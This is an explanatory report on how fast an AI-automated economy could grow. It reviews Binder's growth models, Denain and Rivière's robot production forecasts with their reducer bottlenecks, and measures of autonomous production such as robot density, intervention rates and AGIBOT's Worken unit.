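A new factory produces nothing until someone finishes it, and the wait matters more when everything else is growing fast. Suppose that capital could grow at a rate a if builders installed it instantly, but that each new machine takes T years to enter service. The machines entering service today came from the smaller economy of T years ago, so the growth rate satisfies:

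g = a × e^(−gT)

With a = 0.8, a one-year delay lowers g to 0.49 and raises the doubling time from about 10 months to 17. If the delay is long compared with the doubling time, better machines barely help, because most of the time is spent waiting.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Because builders add materials gradually, the average wait between adding materials and starting production is about half the construction time. In the full model, Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Combined with doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel, this reduces growth at emergency utilisation to 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. Much longer waits, two years for buildings and six months for equipment, reduce the central growth estimate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. Slow construction could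 therefore add months to the doubling time, but would not by itself return it to decades.

Some readers of Binder's series suspect that nobody could double the output of the most advanced chips every year, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry in advance. He concedes that he could have missed a bottleneck because his data group it into a broader category.

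That concession matters because an input-output table that gives a specialised industry the average capital needs of its group can't show whether one type of machine is unusually hard to copy. For example, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Older chips might be easier to produce in bulk, but Binder has not shown that robots could run on them at a reasonable cost.

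### Who would consume or buy it all

People would want to consume some of the output. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double in size every 20 months, and the goods and services going to people would double at the same rate.

Economists have a standard rule, named after Frank Ramsey, for how fast an economy should grow if its members want to enjoy some of the output now:

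g = (g* − ρ)/η

Here g* is the fastest possible rate, ρ measures how much people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, the 0.59 from the previous calculation falls to 0.33, a doubling time of a little over two years. Binder's illustration gives a similar rate, 0.32. If people keep a share of the output, two years is a fairer summary of the results than one.

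Competition could push reinvestment higher. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. Governments that fear their neighbours might well choose to reinvest everything, but their citizens might not want to. Even China, which is known for heavy investment, invests only about 40% of its GDP.

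A related objection is that nobody would buy so much, and one reader asked who would want a new car every other day. During rapid growth, though, the main customers would be other producers. Mines would buy trucks, truck factories would buy steel, and steel mills would buy ore. Binder also points out that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions. Another reader replied that an arms race between states could absorb any amount of output.

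Buyers are unlikely to run out during the first few doublings, if people have the income to buy. But companies invest because they expect to sell something eventually, and an industry that doubled every year would grow tenfold within about four years. A company deciding whether to build a factory with a ten-year life would have to consider demand beyond that point. The growth calculation leaves out this decision because it assumes that owners reinvest as much as the model allows.

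### Permission to build

Binder expects regulation to slow automation but doubts that governments could stop it. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base.

This argument is strongest for ordinary factories, which companies can build almost anywhere, and weaker for inputs that come from a few places. A small group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them could slow everyone else, although the group would be hard to hold together because each member could profit by leaving.

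Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, describes yearly doubling as robust even to heavy regulation. That is fair for costs, since the 2017 figures come from a regulated economy and already include the cost of compliance. The same reasoning does not extend to delays. When Binder estimates the shortest possible construction times later in the series, he assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and administration, so his estimates would not cover a factory that took six months to build and three years to approve.

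### Changing the methods

The calculation so far keeps 2017 production methods and replaces only the workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder also lets the methods change, but only to techniques that exist now or existed in the past. His central range for the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from removing things that exist only for people, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. With construction times close to the fastest achieved so far, this change alone brings the growth rate to 0.88. Another gain comes from building less durable machines. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long spends most of its life as a negligible part of industry. A cheaper one that wears out sooner would be a better investment.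 Better management and a shift towards methods that use more labour and less capital raise the rate further, to between 1.28 and 1.41.

Older American methods could raise the growth rate further. The rate Binder calculates from the 1947 tables is more than twice the rate for 2017. Since 1947, companies have replaced expensive workers with even more expensive equipment, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. If robots made labour cheap again, a 1947 mill that needs fifty workers could be a better design to copy than a modern one that needs five.

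These gains are less certain than the original result. As Binder says, removing offices is the safest assumption. For the flimsier machines, he used an AI model's estimates of how far engineers could strip down each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. He could also compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their predecessors, because an accountant's job, for example, was very different in 1947 and 2017.

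Binder has also considered how fast energy supply could reproduce if engineers redesigned it for that purpose. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. He sketches a thin plastic-film panel that lasts one year, connected to iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time needed to build them, energy needs would limit the system to doubling about every 16 days.

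Nobody has built such a system, and engineers have tested one of the catalysts in its batteries for only hundreds of hours. The 16-day figure is also a minimum that accounts only for energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be slower to reproduce, because they need longer supply chains. With current methods and no human overhead, even free energy would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

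### What carries the conclusion

If the tables are accurate and machines can replace nearly all industrial labour at roughly the assumed cost, it follows arithmetically that output can double in one to two years once industry has the right mix. Expensive ore, electrification and construction delays change the doubling time by months. Chipmaking seems to be the only area where the estimate could be wrong by much more.

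The conclusion depends on assumptions for which the tables contain no evidence, namely that a $30,000 robot will be able to do the work of four people and that a few thousand dollars of computing will be enough to direct it. Binder accepts this, writing that the standard forecast of slow growth amounts to a prediction that full automation will not happen. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because the models predicting it go far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

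Binder's growth rate depends mainly on mines, factories, construction sites and utilities, so automation would not have to reach every job. He expects engineers to automate the last few tasks in those industries before a shortage of people holds back growth.

American history offers some support for that expectation. Businesses kept finding new tasks to automate between 1950 and 2023, though far more slowly than Binder's scenario requires. But Jones and Tonetti calculated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving at the historical rate, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines do little for an economy if they can't take on new tasks, so growth could be severely limited if the last few per cent of tasks are hard to automate.

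Physical tasks may be the slowest to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named partly after the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than movement. In its numerical example, computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92, because the example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing.

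That multiple is an assumption, and the growth rate is low for AI computing. If computing power doubled every year instead, the same example would put cognitive automation a little over three years away and physical automation about 27 years away. For the two decades or so between those dates, AI could do all the office work, but people would still do the driving, lifting and repairs, so industry could grow only as fast as people could equip and staff new plants.

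## How quickly robots and factories could be built

Even if machines could do every industrial job tomorrow, output would still take several years to double for the first time. Yearly doubling needs an economy that mainly produces machines, metals and buildings, but today's rich economies mainly serve consumers. Machinery's share of US output would have to rise about 15-fold to reach Binder's fastest-growing mix of output. A company building robots on a huge scale would also need machine tools to cut the parts, and the firms that make them are too small to equip it quickly.

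Binder therefore expects shortages at first. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Owners would restart idle factories to take advantage of the high prices.

### An automated industry that starts from nothing

Binder models these early years in *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, beginning with a simplified case. Investors put a fraction f of GDP each year into a separate, fully automated industry, which also reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, K, grows at rate g from its own output and also receives the investors' money:

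dK/dt = gK + fY

Y is the GDP of the existing economy, which stays constant. Total output has doubled when the new industry produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital, that happens when K reaches vY, after a time of:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f)

The US has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, including housing, so v is about 2.6. With g = 0.6 and f = 13%, roughly the share of GDP that Americans spend on buildings and equipment, the first doubling takes a little over four years. If investors put in 0.1% of GDP, it takes about 12 years. Cutting investment 130-fold only about triples the time because the industry's own growth soon matters more than outside investment. Binder gives similar figures, about five and 12 years.

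This case assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the investors order. The full model drops that assumption and divides the US economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its equipment allows. An imaginary planner decides what to build, while households keep consuming what they do now. The planner's ultimate goal hardly affects the result, because over a long period the fastest way to get more electricity or more shoes is to build up the machine-making industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver going a long way will detour to reach the motorway.

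In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry uses energy.

| Utilities output, compared with today | Years, if plants run as they do now | Years, if plants run day and night |
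|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Those figures assume new plants start work as soon as they are paid for. The next table includes construction delays and a limit on the share of GDP that the owners reinvest.

| Share of GDP reinvested | Construction delay | Years to 2 times | Years to 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
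| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

In a summary for general readers, Binder wrote that electricity would double in about four years and again in about two more, which fits the first row. But every row assumes plants run day and night from the start. With both today's operating hours and construction delays, the first doubling would take longer. The second doubling would be much quicker than the first only if owners reinvested heavily.

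Binder found few ways to build robots and factories faster. Reinvesting more than about 70% of GDP makes no difference, because the machine-making industries can't expand any more quickly. Demolishing houses, shops and offices to reuse their materials saves a few months at most, because most of these buildings are in use and a house contains little that a factory needs.

The model assumes that automation is complete on the first day, which makes its growth too fast. It also starts from today's economy, which makes its growth too slow, because companies would probably have built many more robots and machine tools by the time AI could do all the work. Binder can't say which error is larger.

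A less visible problem is that the model treats all machinery as one industry, so a shortage of one crucial machine tool doesn't slow anything down if pump makers can expand. Finding such shortages requires counting individual parts. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* similarly leaves out the multi-year order backlogs for turbines and transformers, on the grounds that they reflect the length of the queue, not the time a turbine takes to make. That is reasonable for an economy that has already adjusted, but in the first few years the queues could be the main limit.

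### Robot production in 2025

Denain and Rivière asked how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that neither money nor demand limited production. They started from output in 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
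| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity. They put more weight on quadrupeds, which customers use for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of a basic quadruped to about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges.

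### Wartime production

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each surge began. The last column is the second factor divided by the first.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
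| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

The estimated speed-up for the most comparable cases is a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped robot output already multiplies by about 2.3 each year. A speed-up in that range would raise this annual growth factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, the same method would give 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030.

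The range leaves out the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Rubber is easy to exclude because American production started near zero, and the industry still took four years to build. The drones are harder to exclude because they are the only robots in the table. Their makers started in small workshops and passed two million drones a year, but growth sped up by less than in any other case.

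Wartime production also differs from a commercial boom because governments could order car factories to make tanks, and no robot company has that power. On the other hand, a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than any weapon in the table.

### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars about eight months after work began on the site. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car factory is faster. Ford switched a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

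The floor space and workers needed to make ten million humanoid robots a year look manageable. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, has a 70,000-square-foot factory that it says will eventually make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that. At that output per square foot, ten million robots a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 very large car plants. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

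The factory makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so this estimate relies on a target at least 12 times its current output. But the assumed production per square foot is close to that of car factories, which make about one vehicle a year for every ten square feet.

### The gears in the joints

Denain and Rivière found that the supply of reducers would limit the production of humanoids before the supply of any other part did. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint, and humanoids use three main types. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so the reducer trades speed for force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy leg.

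| Type of reducer | Typical joint | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thigh | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbow | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave | Wrist | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Three million planetary reducers, at six per robot, would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025. This assumes that other buyers, including the makers of factory robots, get none.

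Even with more reducers, current output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year. Current output of servo motors would support about 4.5 million. Making ten million a year would require 20 times as many planetary reducers, eight times as many torque sensors and more than twice as many servo motors. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are already plentiful.

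Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators, or powered joints, in its body and 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Denain and Rivière estimate that each robot could need at least three times as many reducers if most companies chose such complex hands. They think simple grippers would be enough for much warehouse and light factory work.

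Analysts disagree about how fast reducer production could grow. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, or to grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. They point out that reducers need micrometre precision but not the clean rooms that chips require. McKinsey is more cautious about strain-wave gears, which need special tooling and long testing before customers will accept them. Suppliers also hesitate to build production lines while orders are small, and small production runs keep robots too expensive to attract large orders. A surge in demand would solve that problem but wouldn't shorten the testing.

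McKinsey also identifies shortages that more gear factories would not fix. The strongest motors use rare-earth magnets, and China does about 90% of the world's magnet processing and refining. Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected Optimus production.

News from the second half of 2026 suggests that suppliers are expanding quickly from a low base. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that EYOU, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. A million joints would be enough for about 36,000 robots with as many body joints as Optimus. Growth at the Taiwanese gear maker Apex Dynamics is healthy but far below the tenfold increase in shipments that EYOU expects. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that Apex had double-digit profit growth in the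 first half of 2026, led by planetary reducers.

New manufacturing methods could help more than extra machines. Most companies cut reducer parts from metal one at a time, which is slow. The China head of the parts maker Schaeffler told a robotics forum that the company has found a way to stamp one type instead (Zhang, 2026, *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*). He added that a single joint still takes dozens of bolts to assemble.

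*China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (Global Times, 2026) includes a forecast that Chinese shipments of strain-wave gears for robots will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. At 12 per robot, and if no other robots used any, that would be enough for fewer than 120,000 humanoids in 2025 and about 1.7 million in 2030. The 2025 estimate is rough, but it is far below the table's limit of one million, which counts all countries and all uses, so strain-wave gears may be scarcer than Denain and Rivière thought.

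### Production by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combined the limits on factories and parts to estimate yearly production rates at the end of 2030, assuming that demand surges at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building plants, which would leave only about two years of full-speed production.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
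| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimates for humanoid robots are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison. Drone production can grow sooner because drone makers don't need special factories.

The estimates assume that ordinary managers, engineers and workers run the expansion. They leave out robots that help build more robots, and very capable AI that finds suppliers, designs simpler gears or plans the factories. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up production only after the first few waves, because there would be too few of them before then. AI management could help from the beginning, so leaving it out may affect the estimates for 2030 more than leaving out robot labor does.

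### Where the two studies agree

Binder's model includes both effects, since machines do all the work from the first day. It has about 20 million robots in use by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder treats the robot study as a rough check on the model and finds the two broadly comparable.

They do match if production follows the middle of the plausible range. Suppose that annual humanoid output grows at a steady rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million at the end of 2030, and keeps growing at that rate for another year. Factories would then have made about 20 million robots in four years. But by the end they would be making 25 million a year and using 150 million planetary reducers a year, 50 times current production of those parts. In the middle of the clearly achievable range, the four-year total would be only about six million robots.

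The two forecasts also cover different places. Binder models only the United States and assumes that all the additional production happens there. Denain and Rivière count robots made anywhere, including China, which has the fastest factory builders and many of the parts suppliers. For the forecasts to agree, the United States would have to make as many robots as Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Binder's robots include self-driving excavators and factory arms, which need fewer scarce parts than humanoids.

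Both studies nevertheless forecast a slow start followed by very fast growth, with millions of robots within about three years rather than months. Neither finds that a shortage of robots would hold industry back for decades. In Binder's model, robots are a small part of the capital industry needs, and power stations take the longest to multiply. Denain and Rivière did not study power stations, so their results cannot be used to check whether electricity supply could double in four years.

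## How to measure the spread of autonomous production

Because both studies expect a slow start, the first years of an industrial explosion could look much like an ordinary boom in robot sales. Fast growth alone would not show that machines were replacing human labour in production, since wartime America multiplied its output of tanks and planes with human workers. The clearest sign would be machine makers growing very fast without using more labour.

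If the makers of machine tools, robots and power equipment doubled their output in a year by doubling the total hours their employees worked, growth would stop when they ran out of people to hire. If they doubled output with the same total hours, each machine would take half as much labour to make, and after three such years an eighth as much. A few years like that would be strong evidence for Binder's forecast, while a decade with excellent robots but no such year would be evidence against it.

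### Doubling times and labour hours

Something that grows by a fraction r each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use grew 9% in 2025, a pace that would double the stock in eight years. Annual installations grew 11%, which would double them in under seven years. In China they grew 20%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which would double them in just under four. Installations show a change in growth sooner than the stock does, because the stock includes robots that factories bought a decade ago.

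Running totals are much less useful, because they can double even when the rate of production is constant. AGIBOT, a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots, announced its 10,000th robot in March 2026, in a notice carried by AAP, and finished its 20,000th in September. Its total doubled in six months, but a factory that made a constant 10,000 robots every six months would have passed both milestones on the same dates, and would then need a year to double its total again to 40,000.

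Robots are also a small part of the machinery that matters. Binder expects a shift towards machinery of all kinds, and monthly production statistics would show the start of that shift long before GDP doubled.

Labour hours per unit are the hours people work divided by the tonnes, cars or machines they produce. A company can lower this figure without saving any labour. For example, a carmaker that spends 20 hours on each car might report 18 after it starts buying finished doors from a supplier, whose workers now spend the other two hours. Statisticians can correct for this by using an input-output table to add up the hours at every stage back to the mine. If l lists the hours worked per dollar of output in each industry, A lists what each industry buys from every industry per dollar of output, and I is the identity matrix, then l(I − A)⁻¹ gives the total hours needed to make a dollar's worth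 of each finished product.

Labor hours per unit can also fall without any machine becoming more autonomous. In the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's forecast, AI coaches people to work faster, so hours per unit would drop sharply while people still did all the physical work.

### The autonomous share

A more direct measure is the share of material that machines handle without a person. For a set of operations, such as the mines and factories of one country:

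autonomous share = Σ(tᵢ × aᵢ) / Σtᵢ

Here tᵢ is the number of tonnes that operation i handles in a year, and aᵢ is the fraction of those tonnes it handles without a person. Each operation therefore counts in proportion to its tonnage.

A mine might have 100 trucks, of which 20 are driverless. Each driverless truck carries three times the load of an ordinary one, and all the trucks make the same number of trips. For every 80 tonnes that the 80 ordinary trucks move, the 20 driverless ones move 60. The autonomous share of tonnage is 60/140, or about 43%, although only 20% of the trucks are driverless.

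A count of trucks can also overstate autonomy. Some manufacturers sell autonomy-ready trucks, which have the wiring and controls already installed, and some counts of autonomous trucks include them. If 30 of the mine's other trucks were autonomy-ready, such a count would give 50 autonomous trucks out of 100. But people would still be driving those 30 trucks, so the autonomous share would still be 43%.

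The result depends heavily on which steps the analyst includes. If the analyst also counts the loading of those 140 tonnes, and people operate all the shovels, the total handled rises to 280 tonnes and the autonomous share falls to 21%. Adding an unattended conveyor belt that carries away all the ore and waste would raise the share to 48%. The belt is automated rather than autonomous, since it makes no choices, so a careful analyst would report such equipment separately.

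Tonnage also gives too much weight to heavy, simple goods. Sand, gravel and similar minerals make up almost half of the material the world uses, so driverless trucks in quarries could raise the global share more than autonomy in all electronics factories combined. A better measure would give a separate share for each industry, or weight operations by the labour they would need without automation.

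A measure also has to define "without a person" for cases where someone in a control room can take over. One strict rule would count a load only if nobody intervened between the shovel and the dump. No statistics agency publishes an autonomous share.

### Why China's robot density fell by 71%

Robot density is much easier to find, but it can change drastically even when nothing changes in the factories. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR yearbook (Müller, 2025), gave China 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, the third-highest density in the world. In April 2026, the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put the figure for the same year at 166, which ranked China 22nd. China still had about two million industrial robots, but the IFR had raised its estimate of the number of workers.

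Dividing the number of robots by the density shows which workforce the IFR must have used each time.

| For 2024 | 2025 yearbook | April 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| China's robot density | 567 | 166 |
| Implied manufacturing workers in China | 36 million | 122 million |
| World robot density | 177 | 132 |
| Implied manufacturing workers in the world | 263 million | 353 million |

An outsider found the problem before the IFR corrected it. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a Substack post by ameliakmichael, did the same division for 2023 and got about 37 million workers. The IFR's president gives the same number in the federation's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* (2024), so it was not an arithmetic error. The figure probably comes from China's statistical yearbook, which lists 35.8 million manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units" in 2023. That category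 leaves out private companies and rural ones. China's economic census for that year found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

The IFR attributed its new figure to updated labour market data from China's statistics bureau. The figure implies 122 million workers, very close to the census total of 123 million, so the new count probably includes the self-employed. The blog post had estimated a density of 167, almost exactly what the IFR later published. The match was partly luck, because the post used the smaller robot stock of 2023 and left out the self-employed, and these two differences nearly cancelled out.

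The revision also lowered the world average from 177 to 132. The implied world manufacturing workforce grew by about 90 million, about 86 million of it in China. Even the new total may be too low. ILO and UN figures suggest that roughly 500 million people work in manufacturing, which would put world density at about 93. The IFR publishes densities for only about 40 countries, which may explain the difference.

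Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, reported that Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the change as a correction. The change reverses the comparison between China and the United States. China's robot density was nearly twice the US figure of 307 under the old figures, and is little more than half of it under the new ones.

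The workforce estimates are still changing. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, published in November 2026, gives 2025 densities of 193 for China and 152 for the world. The world figure is 15% higher than April's, but the number of robots grew only 9%, so the IFR must have cut its estimate of the world's workers by around 20 million. South Korea's density, the highest in the world, dropped from 1,220 to 1,066 with no explanation. Anyone who uses density to follow automation over several years should recalculate the whole series with one definition of a worker.

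### What robot counts get wrong

Robot numbers are more reliable than densities, but nobody counts the robots in use. Müller explains that for every country except Japan, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that each robot stays in service for exactly 12 years. A study in 2000 suggested that the average service life might be nearer 15 years. Cheap robots may last less than five years, and one that breaks after four stays in the statistics for another eight. As cheap models spread, the IFR's figure will increasingly overstate the number of robots in use.

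The IFR also accepts shipment counts in place of installation counts, because many suppliers know only what they shipped. A robot that spends a year in a warehouse can therefore count as installed. To keep companies' sales secret, the IFR withholds any figure that comes from fewer than four reports. If only three companies sold robots for metal casting in some country, the table would show zero for casting, and the robots would appear under a less specific category.

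The IFR's count of industrial robots leaves out some machines that matter to autonomous production. The IFR classes a wheeled robot that carries parts around a factory as a service robot. If the robot has an arm on top, the arm is classed as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot. A driverless mining truck is not an industrial robot either.

Other definitions give very different totals. China's statistics bureau counted nearly 370,000 industrial robots produced in the first half of 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese factories keep robot roll out despite global decline*. The IFR counted 354,000 installed in China in the whole year, of which Chinese suppliers sold 195,000. Exports and production by foreign-owned factories in China would explain some of the difference. But at the bureau's pace, China would have made about 740,000 robots in 2025. The IFR counted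 only a little over 600,000 installed worldwide that year, so the two organisations are almost certainly counting different things.

Financial incentives can also distort robot figures. Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of locally made robots in 2014, and other Chinese cities have similar schemes. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, warn that such subsidies give companies a reason to exaggerate their purchases, and that robot start-ups may inflate their sales to attract customers and investors. The IFR collects its figures from suppliers and their associations, so buyers' false subsidy claims may not affect them, but suppliers' inflated sales could. The size of the effect is unclear.

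Even a genuine sale may be weak evidence of demand. In 2025 the state-backed telephone company China Mobile, which is also an investor in Unitree, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, AGIBOT and others.

The gap between robots sold and work done is probably widest for humanoids. Data from China's industry ministry suggest that the country could make more than 100,000 in 2026, compared with about 16,000 worldwide in 2025. *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (Shanghai Municipal Government, July 2026) describes an AGIBOT factory deployment of eight robots. Grant-Chapman and colleagues note that many of the uses companies advertise still need a person to pilot the robot remotely. Shipment figures include these robots even though they contribute nothing to autonomous production.

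### How often people step in

An intervention rate is the number of times people have to correct, restart or take over from a machine, divided by its operating hours. It shows how much labour the machine still needs. If a robot needs help twice an hour and each problem takes three minutes to fix, it uses six minutes of a person's time per hour. One person could then look after ten robots at most, and fewer in practice, because two robots will sometimes need help at the same time. Halving the rate would double the limit to 20.

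Companies seldom publish this rate. The closest figure for a factory humanoid is in CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026), which reports that a robot at a tablet factory in Nanchang completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or about one task every 13 seconds.

The run was too short to show that errors are rare. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no errors in n hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 3/n an hour. Eight hours without an error are therefore compatible with an average of one error every 2 hours and 40 minutes. To show that errors happen less than once a week, the robot would have to run for three weeks without one. AGIBOT also reported errors rather than interventions, so its count could miss times when a person stepped in before an error occurred.

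A low intervention rate can also hide poor performance. A driverless truck that parks whenever it rains may never need human help, but it moves no ore while it waits. Operators should therefore publish intervention rates together with output, and describe the operating conditions.

### Decisions nobody approves

The measures above cover physical work. For AI-directed production, the closest equivalent is the share of planning decisions that a system carries out without a person's approval. A company could calculate this share from the logs of its planning software, but a simple count of decisions would be misleading.

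Suppose a system places 1,000 orders in a week and sends ten of them to a human planner. By number, 99% go through without approval. But if those ten orders are for steel during a strike at the mill and make up half of the week's spending, the share by value is only 50%, and the planner still makes the most important decisions.

Approval can also be a formality. A planner who clicks "accept" on 500 recommendations a day is probably not directing anything, even though the log records a person's approval of each one. Old-fashioned software that reorders bolts when the bin runs low would score 100% on this measure without any AI. A better measure, for which no agency collects data, would cover only decisions that fixed rules can't settle, weight them by cost, and record how often people change the system's choice.

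### Measuring useful work: the Worken

On 29 October 2026, AGIBOT proposed a unit that would measure the work robots do instead of the number sold. AGIBOT (2026) called it the Worken, "a proposed framework for measuring the productive work performed by robots". Peng Zhihui, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, compared it to horsepower in the age of steam, according to 温 (2026), in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*. The formula is:

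Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output efficiency ratio

Hu (2026) recounts in *给机器人算“绩效”* how Peng explained each factor to reporters. Active robots are those on the job, not those in a warehouse. Autonomous hours are those in which the robot does not depend on people. The efficiency ratio is the number of people whose work would create as much value as the robot's. Ten robots that each worked 16 hours autonomously at half a person's pace would score 10 × 16 × 0.5 = 80 Worken, so one Worken is roughly one hour of human work.

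This measure is a real improvement on shipments because idle and remotely piloted robots would score zero. It is also to the company's credit, since it leads the world in humanoid shipments and could have kept quoting them. But the two other factors are hard to measure. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, points out that the time a robot is switched on often includes interventions, resets and pauses to cool down. The comparison with people also depends on how narrowly the company defines the task. A robot may match a person at moving identical trays but fail when a bin arrives the wrong way round, which a person would hardly notice.

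AGIBOT's highest score so far, from a theme park in Zhuhai, shows the difficulty. The 300 robots there earned 33,480 Worken, or about 112 each. They started in late September, so if the score covers the five weeks up to the announcement, each one did the equivalent of about three hours of human work a day. The robots entertain and guide visitors, which is not industrial output. Many of the visitors presumably come to see robots, so it is hard to say how much human work this is worth.

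The formula also leaves out the people who look after the robots. AGIBOT began with one employee per robot and later reached one for every three, with a target of one for every ten by the end of 2026. At one for every three, 300 robots need 100 attendants. If the robots worked at half a person's pace, they would do 150 hours of human work each hour, for a net saving of 50 hours. At a third of a person's pace, they would save nothing. Peng seems to see the problem, since he told reporters that customers will never buy on a large scale if every robot comes with an attendant. Subtracting the attendants' hours would make the Worken much more informative.

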